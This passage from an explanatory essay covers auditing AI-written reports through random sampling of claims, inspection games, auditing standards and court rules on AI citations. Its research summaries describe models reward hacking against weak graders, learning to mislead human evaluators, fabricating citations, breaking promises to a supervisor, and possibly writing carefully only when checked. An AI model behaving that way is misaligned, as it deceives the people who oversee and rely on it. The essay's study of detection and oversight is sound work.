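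Counting every claim excluded from sampling as wrong can add work. If the reader of the drug report decided never to check 20 trivial background claims, the tolerable total for the rest would fall from 84 to 64, and the number of sampled checks would rise from 25 to 32. The seven extra checks would take more than an hour. It is usually better to give every claim some chance of selection, as the PCAOB recommends for representative samples.

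### Errors that look right

Drawing a false claim doesn't help if the reader then accepts it. For a single error, the chance of a catch is:

P(catch) = s × b / n

The fraction b / n is the chance of drawing the claim, and s is the chance that the checker recognises this error. Verma found a 37% catch rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on wrong pages in court opinions. At that rate, 30 checks in a report of 300 claims would have only a 3.7% chance of catching a single such error. Checking every claim would raise this only to 37%.

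More thorough checks may therefore be more useful than additional ones. Suppose a 10-minute check catches 40% of well-disguised errors and a 20-minute check catches 90%. In five hours, the reader can do 30 quick checks, with a 4% chance of catching a single disguised error, or 15 thorough ones, with a 4.5% chance. The thorough check is better here because it takes twice as long but catches more than twice as many disguised errors. The drawback is that a smaller sample gives a weaker limit on ordinary errors that a quick check would have caught.

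An author may also control the evidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), warns that collusion to deceive an auditor can make false evidence seem persuasive. One of its remedies is for the auditor to ask outsiders directly and keep control of the request. In one of its examples, an auditor asks a bank to confirm an account in the name of an offshore subsidiary and learns that the account doesn't exist.

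Someone checking a citation can take a similar step by finding the source independently instead of following the report's link. It also helps to look for a second source with its own data, since two web pages that repeat the same press release are not independent, even if they agree. These searches take longer than opening a link, so they make most sense for claims that could change the decision.

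### False statements that are not on the list

If the reader samples only cited claims, an author can reduce a false claim's chance of selection from 10% to zero by removing its citation.

Auditors face a similar problem with changes that a company makes directly to its published figures without recording them in its books. The IAASB requires auditors to obtain evidence that their list of entries and adjustments is complete.

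A reader can test whether a list of a report's claims is complete by picking 20 sentences at random from the report and looking for their claims on the list. If none are missing, the reader can be 95% confident that at most 14% of the report's sentences contain an unlisted claim. This test is especially useful if an AI system compiled the list, and even more so if the same system wrote the report.

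The reader can then add uncited claims to the list and count as wrong any they can't confirm, though checking these claims requires new research. In the drug example, the reader instead set aside a weight of 16 for errors in uncited claims. That allowance is safe against an author who hides errors there only if the uncited claims weigh no more than 16 in total. Omissions need the reverse test described earlier.

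### Choosing checks when the author knows the odds

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) reports that the field began with arms control in the 1960s and has since spread to auditing. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) describes a related model in which a defender randomly chooses which targets to protect and an attacker picks one target.

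In a simple example, a text makes four claims, which would do harm of 10, 5, 2 and 1 if false. The author knows how likely the reader is to check each claim and falsifies one of them. The reader has time to check only one claim, and will always notice if it is false. A false claim does no harm if the reader checks it and its full harm, h, otherwise. The expected harm from falsifying a claim is therefore h × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the reader checks it.

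| How the reader chooses | Chance of checking each claim | Worst expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 7.5 |
| In proportion to harm | 10/18, 5/18, 2/18, 1/18 | 4.44 |
| Best mix | 2/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 3.33 |

In the first two rows, the author does best by falsifying the first claim. With the best mix, falsifying either of the first two claims gives the same expected harm, since 10 × 1/3 and 5 × 2/3 are both 3.33. Falsifying either of the other two causes a harm of at most 2, so the reader doesn't check them.

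The reader cannot improve on 3.33, because that would require checking the first claim with probability above 2/3 and the second with probability above 1/3. These add up to more than 1, and the reader has only one check. The author can also guarantee 3.33 without knowing the reader's probabilities by falsifying the first claim one time in three and the second two times in three.

For any list of harms, the best chance of checking a claim is:

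p = max(0, 1 − V/h)

The reader sets V, the worst expected harm, so that the chances of checking each claim add up to the number of checks available. The reader checks each claim with a harm above V with just enough probability to bring its expected harm down to V, and doesn't check the other claims.

*GUARD* (2025) gives an equivalent way to find which targets need protection, which is to rank them by value and work down the list until the defender's resources run out. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) shows that with only two targets and one guard, the defender does best by guarding each target with probability proportional to its value. The best mix above likewise divides the check between the first two claims in the ratio 10 to 5.

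This rule assumes that the author falsifies only one claim. It fails badly against many small errors because it never checks claims with a harm below V. With 30 checks of the drug report, V is 4.4, so each key claim has a 96% chance of being checked, each supporting claim has a 56% chance, and the background claims have none. An author could falsify all 250 background claims without risk of detection, and their total weight would be about three times the tolerable weight of 84.

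The table compares three ways of using the 30 checks. In the last row, the reader makes the 25 weighted draws independently, because an author who knew the order of the list could exploit selection at fixed intervals.

| Plan | Worst expected harm from one error | Chance of catching at least one of 84 false background claims |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all 300 claims | 90 | Over 99.9% |
| Placement rule | 4.4 | 0% |
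| Five key claims, then 25 draws in proportion to weight | 7.0 | 96% |

The third plan is the best choice for most readers. It allows somewhat more harm from a single error than the placement rule does, but it protects against many small errors. It is also safer if the reader misjudges a claim, because the placement rule would never check a dangerous claim that the reader mistook for background.

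### How auditors look for fraud

The IAASB defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. It warns that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, and that methods that detect errors may not detect fraud. Fraud by managers is especially hard to detect because they can change the records and override the controls meant to stop other employees.

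Auditing standards therefore don't rely on sampling alone to find fraud. The PCAOB considers sampling especially useful for accounts the auditor has no special knowledge of. The IAASB adds checks where fraud is likely to be hidden. Auditors must test entries made at the end of the reporting period, when fraudulent entries are common, even if they think managers are unlikely to have overridden the controls. They must also start by presuming a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue.

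Statements in the summary may be an AI report's closest equivalent to year-end entries. They often have no citation of their own, and people may act on them without reading further. It makes sense to compare each one with the body of the report, in addition to drawing a random sample.

The IAASB also requires an element of unpredictability in the type, timing and extent of audit procedures, because people who know the usual tests are better placed to hide fraud from them. Its examples include:

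- testing accounts that seem too small to matter
- changing the sampling method or the way the auditor groups items
- visiting a site unannounced
- using software to search every transaction for anomalies

These requirements appear in a revised standard that applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, which means the 2027 accounts for companies that report by calendar year. IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, a fact sheet on the changes, lists unpredictability and the testing of accounting entries among the areas the revision strengthens.

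Random selection makes it impossible to predict which claims a reader will check, and the IAASB's approach also makes it harder to predict how they will check them. Suppose a reader has time either to compare a claim's numbers with the source or to judge whether the source supports its wording, but not both. If the reader always checks the numbers and finds no errors in 30 claims, they can be 95% confident that at most 9.5% of all the claims have wrong numbers, but an author can overstate findings without any risk of being caught. If the reader instead tosses a coin to choose the check for each claim, each type of error gets about 15 checks. If those find no errors, the limit for each type rises to about 18%, but the author risks being caught for either one.

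The IAASB ordinarily treats fraud by senior managers as material whatever the amount, because it casts doubt on the people responsible for the company's controls. When auditors find a misstatement due to fraud, they must reconsider whether the evidence they have already accepted is reliable. Likewise, a reader who finds a disguised error in an AI report should recheck claims that have already passed, using a different method, because the earlier checks may have missed other errors of the same kind.

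## Does the chance of being checked change what an AI system writes?

Checking a random sample of claims in a finished text lets a reader estimate the most errors it is likely to contain, even if they never tell anyone what they found. Tax authorities also use samples as a deterrent, auditing a small share of returns to give all taxpayers a reason to file honestly. This works only if whoever produced the errors faces consequences.

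A developer can deter errors by checking a sample of what a model writes during training and rewarding the model based on the results. A company that buys thousands of AI reports can also warn its supplier that it will check some of them. Someone with a single AI report can't deter errors, because the text already exists and finding an error won't change the model that wrote it.

### When cheating does not pay

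Suppose an author gains g by making up a claim instead of doing the research. With probability c someone catches the false claim, which costs the author L. The expected profit from cheating is g − c × L, so cheating doesn't pay when:

c × L > g

If a reader checks 30 of 300 claims and recognises 80% of the false ones among them, c is 8%. The loss then has to be more than 12.5 times the gain.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive the same kind of condition for loan applicants. In their example, an applicant can qualify by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by faking a statement of assets, at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught adds a cost of 2. The two options cost the same on average when the chance of detection is 20%, so the applicant fakes below that and earns the credential above it. At 5%, for example, faking costs 0.2 + 0.1 =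 0.3 on average, and at 40% it costs 1.0.

Only the product of the chance of detection and the loss affects behaviour in this model, so dividing the chance by five and multiplying the loss by five deters equally well. But audits sometimes flag honest applicants, and a severe penalty harms them more. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers frequent checks with mild penalties.

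### Why checking tends to fade

The condition assumes that the checks take place. But if every author is honest, checking takes time and finds nothing, so the auditor has a reason to stop. Once the auditor stops, authors gain by cheating. When they cheat, checking becomes worthwhile again, and when the auditor checks everything, authors go back to being honest. The only equilibrium of this inspection game is therefore mixed, meaning that the author cheats some of the time and the auditor checks some of the time.

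Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this game to AI training. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. In their model, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to have an answer examined. At the mixed equilibrium:

Share of honest answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

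Share of answers audited = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The auditor earns r_catch for catching a bad answer, and loses r_fp for a false alarm and r_audit for every audit. The solver receives r_A if the auditor passes its answer or doesn't audit it, and r_M if the auditor catches it. Ω is the solver's extra gain from a bad answer, for instance because users prefer a persuasive wrong answer to an admission of ignorance.

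Here is a case with invented numbers. Let r_A be 1, r_M be −1 and Ω be 0.5, so the auditor examines 0.5 / 2, or 25%, of answers. Let r_catch be 1, r_fp be 0.2 and r_audit be 0.1, so 0.9 / 1.2, or 75%, of answers are honest. The table shows what happens when one number changes:

| Change | Answers audited | Bad answers | Bad answers that escape audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 18.8% |
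| r_M lowered from −1 to −3 | 12.5% | 25% | 21.9% |
| Cost of an audit halved | 25% | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| Reward for a catch doubled | 25% | 13.6% | 10.2% |

In the second row, a much harsher penalty halves the auditing but leaves the number of bad answers unchanged, so more of them escape. This is because each side's behaviour has to leave the other indifferent between its options. If the solver loses more when caught, fewer audits are enough to make it indifferent between honesty and cheating. The auditor's rewards haven't changed, so auditing still becomes just worthwhile when 25% of answers are bad. Bad answers will become less common only if checking takes fewer resources or the auditor gains more from catching a bad answer.

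Agarwal and colleagues point out that this equilibrium generally isn't stable under training, so the two models may never settle into it. The examiner's mistakes also raise the audit rate needed to keep the solver indifferent, because honest answers get punished too. With GauntletScore's average rates of missed errors and false alarms, that rate would be 42% of answers instead of 25%.

### Committing to a rate of checking

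An auditor can escape the cycle by setting the rate of checks in advance and keeping to it even when the checks find nothing. In the example above, any fixed rate over 25% would make honesty the better choice.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this kind of commitment for agencies that pay benefits or make loans. In one example, applicants of a lower type are entitled to 1 and those of a higher type to 2. A lower-type applicant who claims to be the higher type loses 4 if audited. Lying therefore yields 2 − 4p on average, where p is the chance of an audit, while honesty yields 1, so the two are equal at p = 25%. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the agency's result is worth almost 1.88. At exactly 25% it could be as low as 0.25, because Das and colleagues assume that indifferent applicants do whatever is worst for the agency. It is therefore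 wise to audit at slightly more than the break-even rate.

They prove four main results:

- A fast algorithm finds a policy as close to the best as desired, although an exactly best policy may not exist.
- An agency that doesn't know its mix of applicants can learn from experience, and its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.
- Changing the audit rates in response to the reports gives no advantage, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments.
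- With a fixed budget, an agency can still compute the best policy, but a budget that is too small may deter nobody. In the example, if the agency can audit fewer than a quarter of applicants, everyone claiming the higher payment is an equilibrium.

They also show that doubling the penalty lets the agency halve its audits without changing anyone's behaviour. Doubling the penalty also halved the number of audits in the inspection game, but here the agency can choose to keep the old rate and have a wider margin of safety.

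These theorems assume that applicants know the audit rates and respond rationally, that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, and that an audit exposes every false report. The last assumption is the hardest to meet for AI citations, because checkers miss some errors.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tested their ideas on programming tasks, using one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small 2024 model, as a solver and another as an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor wrote a test that the program should fail if it had a bug, or declined. A controller chose between eight sets of rewards, adjusting its choice over 80 rounds to favour sets that had recently led to good outcomes. A good outcome was mainly a correct program, and the worst outcome was an uncaught bug.

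The researchers counted a hallucination whenever the solver submitted a wrong program:

| Training | Hallucinations, share of all samples |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, rewards chosen by the controller | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% below the best of the three baselines. Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer, and it mostly declined tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to attempt the tasks it had declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% when they forced it to attempt every task. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the hallucination rate was 56.8%, against 84.0% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, but the solver also produced fewer correct programs overall.

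In one failed run, which used the fixed default rewards, the auditor almost stopped checking after the solver improved, as the inspection game predicts. Partway through the run, the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of the time. In another failed run, the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it a small reward for declining, and it declined 97.5% of the tasks.

The experiment concerned code, not citations, and a computer can test whether code works by running it. The researchers trained each version only once. Nobody has yet shown that the same method reduces false citations.

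### What sampled checks reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A developer who lacks the resources to check every claim can score each response on a random sample of b claims.

One option is to score each response in training by the share of its sampled claims that their sources support. If a share p of the claims is unsupported, this score averages 1 − p, whatever the sample size. A score from five claims is too noisy to judge one report, but training averages over thousands of responses, so even one check per response favors supported claims on average.

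The other option is to pass the response only if all b checked claims are supported. The average score is then roughly (1 − p)^b, where p is the error rate, which punishes errors more heavily. With five checks, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% raises the average score from 0.59 to 0.77. With 30 checks and a 20% error rate, only about 1 response in 800 passes. If training compares eight responses at a time, 99% of the groups contain no pass and give the model nothing to learn from.

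Both scores reward padding. Suppose a response has ten claims, two of them wrong, and the model adds 30 true but trivial ones:

| Average score | 10 claims, 2 wrong | 40 claims, 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported share of a sample | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Pass or fail on five sampled claims | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Pass or fail on every claim | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the estimated number of errors | −2 | −2 |

The last row multiplies the sample's error rate by the number of claims. This makes padding useless and still requires checking only a sample. But a model could get a perfect score by writing nothing, so the developer also has to reward useful content.

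Training experiments show similar problems. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for factual precision raised the share of claims that were supported by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's responses won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's responses. Some of the added facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision.

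That remedy may be fragile. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a small model with the same method, using a tenth of the original training. The reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which appeared in 36% of the model's biographies. Such claims were about as common with other training methods that produced long answers, so although the reward favours padding, the study doesn't show that it caused the padding. None of the five methods the researchers compared produced a model that was significantly more factual overall than the untrained one.

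Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained a model with a reward based on the whole response. The reward was 1 if an AI checker found nothing in the response that contradicted a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. The share of wrong claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a reward based on the share of claims that were supported. The model had learned to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

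A model can exploit this reward by writing less, because a short answer has fewer chances to fail. Chen and colleagues found that the model drifted towards very short, uninformative answers unless they kept it close to its original behaviour. The checker also flagged only contradictions, so an invented detail could pass if no page mentioned it.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses padding by requiring each part of a response to be both necessary and correct. On one medical test, this raised the win rate against the original model to 68.0%, from 10.6% with a reward for coverage alone, and responses were shorter.

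Rewards for citations are already in use. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the training of a research agent, an AI judge scores each cited claim 1, 0.5 or 0 according to how well the cited passages support it. A claim without a citation gets full marks if the judge decides it didn't need one. A model could do well on such a reward by copying its sources, because copied sentences are easy to support even if they don't answer the question. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models trained on rewards for source support did learn to copy, and that common defences only moved the problem elsewhere.

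### Should training checks be random?

A score that is right on average may still be a poor guide if there are few checks. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a model could get credit for programs that passed weak tests without solving the problem, and the researchers could run only a limited number of stronger tests. When they chose where to run them at random, late cheating rates were 36% to 56%. Starting with the problems where the fewest attempts had passed the weak tests brought cheating close to zero, with about half as many strong tests.

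This may be because the training method scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem. If only one attempt in eight passes, it gets a boost seven times as large as each pass gets when seven in eight pass. Training therefore reinforces cheating most when it succeeds on a hard problem, where few other attempts pass.

Targeting audits can teach a model how to avoid them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compared random audits with audits of responses on which two automatic graders disagreed by more than a set amount. The two methods were about equally effective per audit. Under targeting, however, about 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below the threshold (interval 0.1% to 7.5%). Under random audits, which have no threshold to stay below, the excess was 0.1%. A developer would probably do best to target the cases where cheating brings the largest gain and keep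 some checks random, much like a reader who checks every key claim and samples the rest.

### Do models learn the errors that graders miss?

Training can make some kinds of error more common if the grader misses them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this with a tiny model that had to replace a string of digits while the grader checked only the last two. During training, the model's scores rose but its answers became less accurate. A reward based only on whether cited sources exist would have the same weakness.

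People can also be weak graders. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models trained with rewards that stood in for human approval. After this training, the error rate of people evaluating the models' answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. The models had become more convincing without getting better at the tasks. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem.

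The most direct evidence on citations is less conclusive. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in models that had only learned to predict text to 56.7% after further training to follow instructions and please users. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but not, on the whole, in the others. Naboulsi also built a simple evaluator that used only surface features of citations. It rated the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

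That would be expected if training had rewarded citations that nobody checked. But Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. A model that simply follows the instruction to supply citations, whether or not it knows any, would produce much the same results. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

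### Can a model be deterred?

Deterrence may not seem to apply to an AI model, because a model has no money to lose and nothing a reader finds after training ends will change it. A company, by contrast, can change its conduct when it hears of a large fine, before anyone has to pay.

For checks to affect what a model writes, training only has to shift its behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when training makes that behaviour more likely, and they don't assume that the model reasons about rewards. In this sense, c × L > g is the condition under which training makes made-up claims rarer, because they score worse on average than honest ones.

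A fine can deter a company that has never paid one, but in ordinary training a model learns only from errors that a grader catches. Checking 2% of claims with a penalty of 50 has the same expected penalty as checking 20% with a penalty of 5. But if a model makes 100 errors of some kind during training, checking 2% has a 13% chance of missing them all, while checking 20% has almost no chance of doing so. Frequent checks therefore matter more in training than the expected penalty alone suggests.

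Some models seem to respond to what they believe about their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that left out safety training. They trained copies on invented documents saying either that the grader rewards honesty or that it rewards finishing the task. The copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader during training. In a separate test, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from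 33 to 86 percentage points.

A belief about grading can change what a model does, which supports the idea that checks can deter careless citation. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that optimizes for its grader's approval may behave differently when no grader is present. If such a model can detect which reports someone will check, it could cite carefully in those and carelessly in the rest. Auditors would then learn little about the unchecked reports from a sample with no errors.

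Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that would make it harder for an AI system to write differently when it will be checked. An AI auditor flags suspicious answers and sends all of them to a judge, who also receives a random share of the unflagged answers. The protocol draws this random sample only after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and it hides the selection from both models. If the share is 5%, each sampled answer counts as 20 in the estimate of the overall error rate, because it also represents unflagged answers the judge doesn't see. Someone monitoring an AI system can apply the same principle by sampling finished reports from its ordinary work instead of giving it a special test.

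## What would an audit of one AI-written report look like?

The following example is invented. A town council is deciding whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. An AI system has written a report in favour of the change, citing 100 sources for 300 claims. A reader who works for the council has time for 70 support checks, which take nearly 12 hours at ten minutes each.

### Writing the plan

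The reader starts by saving a copy of the report, because the audit will cover only that version and the same system might write a different text if asked again.

Next, the reader writes down what counts as an error. A claim is wrong if its source doesn't support it as worded and the difference could matter to a council choosing buses. Rounding 11.8% to 12% is not an error, but presenting a bus's range measured in summer as a year-round figure is. If the reader can't obtain a source in any form, the claim counts as wrong. The reader will tolerate an error rate of up to 5% and wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher.

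The plan must also specify what happens after each possible result. When Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore, they committed their stopping plan to version control, which records every change to a file. Their script would not run if anyone had altered the plan. A council employee can get much of the same protection by emailing the plan to a colleague before the first check.

### Carrying out the checks

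Software splits the report into claims, and the reader corrects the list and marks any statements that have no citation. Other software then looks up all 100 sources. Suppose it fails to find 12, and the reader finds them all by hand in about 15 minutes. Most of the 12 are books and local government documents that the databases don't cover. The support checks will probably open only about half of the sources, so this lookup is the only check on the rest.

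The reader then checks the ten claims on which the recommendation rests, such as the price of a bus, its winter range and its battery life. It makes sense to check these before the others because if the winter range were wrong and the buses couldn't complete their routes, the recommendation would fail and the reader could skip the other ten hours of checks. In this case, the sources support all ten claims.

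That leaves 290 claims. The reader numbers them, has a spreadsheet draw 60 at random without repeats, and records each check so that someone else could repeat it:

| Claim | Why the reader checked it | What the source contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range falls by a third in freezing weather | Key claim | A 34% fall at −5 °C, page 14 | Supported |
| Drivers prefer electric buses | Random draw | A survey of 410 drivers, 71% in favour, page 6 | Supported |
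| Forty cities have replaced all their diesel buses | Random draw | Forty cities with at least one electric bus, page 3 | Not supported |

The page number matters most in this record because a colleague who doubts a result can look at one page instead of repeating the whole check.

### Deciding what to do

The rules below are for this case only and don't come from an auditing standard. The upper limits use the exact formula for a random sample from a finite list.

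| Errors in the 60 random checks | Upper limit for the 290 claims | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 claims (4.1%) | Accept the report |
| 1 | 20 claims (6.9%) | Correct the error and draw 26 more claims; accept if all 26 are right |
| 2 | 27 claims (9.3%) | Reject the report or check everything |
| 3 | 33 claims (11.4%) | Reject the report or check everything |

**If the sample contains no errors, the report passes.** A sample of 60 would miss every wrong claim 4.6% of the time if 13 of the 290 claims were wrong, and 5.8% of the time if 12 were. The reader can therefore be 95% confident that at most 12 claims are wrong, which is fewer than the 14 that a 5% error rate would allow.

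The reader still can't say that the 290 claims contain no errors. If exactly one were wrong, the sample of 60 would have had only about a 21% chance of including it. The council can accept this because none of those claims should be able to overturn the recommendation alone. If the reader has misjudged which claims are decisive, the sample could easily miss an error that does overturn it.

The limit also depends on the reader recognising every error they examine. A reader who notices only 80% of errors could have 16 wrong claims (5.5%) left after a clean sample, more than they meant to tolerate.

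Suppose the claim about forty cities is the only sampled claim that fails. The upper limit rises to 20 wrong claims, so the reader can't accept the report yet. The report may still be good, because even if only three of its 290 claims are wrong, a sample of 60 will find at least one of them half the time.

For this reason the plan allows a second draw of 26 claims from the 230 that the reader hasn't checked. It takes another four hours and 20 minutes and raises that good report's chance of passing from 50% to 81%. A report with 15 wrong claims, just above the tolerable rate, has a 4.9% chance of passing at either stage. These figures hold only if the second draw was in the plan from the start.

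The reader should make the second draw before looking for related errors, and should judge the 26 claims as the report originally worded them. Otherwise they might correct errors that the draw would have caught. Other claims that cite the same source are worth checking after that, as is any other statement about what "all" cities have done. If all 26 claims are right, at most 14 of the 290 were originally wrong, and the reader has corrected at least one of those. If any of the 26 is wrong, the report fails.

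If the 60 checks find **three errors**, up to 33 of the claims could be wrong, so the report would fail even if the council tolerated 10%. A second draw would probably waste time. At that error rate, about 12 of the 230 unchecked claims would be wrong, and 26 more checks would find at least one of them 77% of the time.

The reader can either reject the report or check the remaining 230 claims, which would take about 38 hours. Full checking is worthwhile if the report contains research that would be hard to replace. Otherwise, commissioning a new report is quicker. The ten key claims passed their checks, so the council can still use them without relying on the rest of the report.

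### Why correcting the errors is not enough

If the reader corrects the three errors and accepts the report, the 230 claims outside the sample remain unchecked. The sample's error rate of about 5% is still the best estimate for those claims, and as many as 30 of them could be wrong.

Reporting the corrected sample as 60 clean checks would be a serious mistake, because it would put the upper limit at 12 wrong claims when it should be 30, even after the corrections.

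Asking the AI system to find and fix similar errors could improve the whole text but could also introduce new ones. The reader would then need a new list of claims and a new random sample, because the old sample came from a different text. The reader would also need to recheck any of the ten key claims whose wording had changed.

Auditing one new version after another raises the risk of incorrect acceptance, just as repeated draws do. If every version has 15 wrong claims, there is a 22% chance that at least one of five will pass. The plan should limit the number of attempts. After two failures, for example, the council could use a different system or have someone write the report from sources they have read.

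### Reporting the conclusion

If the sample is clean, the reader could write:

> The sources support all ten claims that the recommendation depends on. A random check of 60 of the other 290 cited claims found no errors, so with 95% confidence at most 12 of the 290 (4.1%) are unsupported, assuming the reviewer missed no errors in those 60.

The reader should attach the plan and the record of checks to this statement. They should also mention that the audit didn't cover uncited statements or look for studies the report left out, and that a source can support a claim and still be wrong.

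Some shorter versions would be misleading. "The report is 95.9% accurate" presents the worst case consistent with the sample as if it were an estimate. "There is a 95% chance that the report is reliable" needs a prior. "We checked the citations and found no errors" implies that someone checked all of them.

If the report passes after one error, the statement should give the results of both stages (one error in 60 checks, then none in the next 26) and the upper limit of 14 wrong claims in the original text. If it fails, the number of errors and the upper limit are still useful to anyone else who has a copy.

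### When every claim needs a check

Whether to sample depends partly on what an undetected error would cost. At $30 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $5. If 2% of the claims are wrong, finding one error takes 50 checks on average, or $250. Checking every claim pays if a typical undetected error would cost more than that. A wrong count of cities with electric buses probably wouldn't cost the council $250, but an error about winter range could cost far more.

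Hobbs and Hinson describe a California case in which an appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 for citing a case that didn't exist. They also describe a federal case against Walmart, in which eight of nine citations from a law firm's AI tool were fictitious. Looking up any two of those nine would have exposed at least one fake. But if a brief has 40 citations and one is fake, a lawyer who looks up 20 at random has a 50% chance of missing it.

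Courts have begun to require full checks. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The court opened its proposed rule changes for comment on September 18, 2026 and published the final rules on November 20. They take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the court's *FRAP and Local Rules*.

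The rule covers both kinds of check. According to РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian news agency's account that draws on Reuters and court documents, filers may use AI but must make sure that their authorities exist, their quotations and citations are accurate, and the decisions support their arguments. If they break the rule, the court can disregard an argument, strike out a document or dismiss the appeal. It can also impose fines and begin disciplinary proceedings. The penalties can fall on the lawyer, the client or both.

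A case from before the rule shows why an existence check wouldn't be enough. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* describes a brief in a discrimination suit against Frontier Airlines. The lawyer who wrote it relied on ChatGPT, and the brief cited nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations and legal points to real ones. The Tenth Circuit fined her $1,000 and referred her to Maryland's disciplinary authorities. In Moore v. City of Del City, the same court upheld the dismissal of a woman's employment claims and gave her misuse of AI as an alternative reason for dismissing the appeal.

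Other courts define the task differently:

| Court | What someone must verify |
|---|---|
| Connecticut state courts | All citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produced |
| Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals | Any part of a document that AI produced or modified |
| One federal judge in Colorado | The accuracy of any language AI drafted, and that all cited authorities are real |

The first row comes from Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The others come from the courts' own texts, the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *ORDER ADOPTING NEW PROCEDURAL RULE* and the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*. Checking only a random sample would not satisfy any of the three requirements. The Oklahoma rule is broader than a citation check because it also covers statements that have no citation.

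The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certification in November 2023 but dropped it in June 2024. According to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court*, many lawyers had objected that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. That is a fair objection to the certificate, but the same responsibility already implied that they should check every citation.

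It is hard to tell how well either approach works. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. Henderson reports that its creator, Damien Charlotin, has found that cases with invented citations fell during the year. Charlotin credits greater awareness and better models. The Tenth Circuit's rule hasn't taken effect yet, so it can't have caused the fall.

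### Testing every transaction by machine

Auditors can also use software to test every item. A program can compare every invoice in a ledger with its order and delivery record, which leaves no sampling risk for that comparison, though forged documents that match each other will still pass.

The standard-setters have not replaced sampling with such tests. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revising its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk, and analytical procedures, which look for unexpected patterns in financial data. It chose general principles over rules for particular technologies and included guidance on judging when a technology is appropriate. The announcement doesn't call for testing whole populations. The consultation page, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, invites comments until December 15, 2026.

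Two of the IAASB's proposed changes still apply to machine testing. The IAASB wants auditors to pay more attention to the purpose of each procedure, and to evaluate more rigorously whether the information they use is relevant and reliable. A program may test every item but test for the wrong thing. For example, a link checker is the wrong test if the reader wants to know whether the sources support the claims.

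### A machine for every claim or a person for some?

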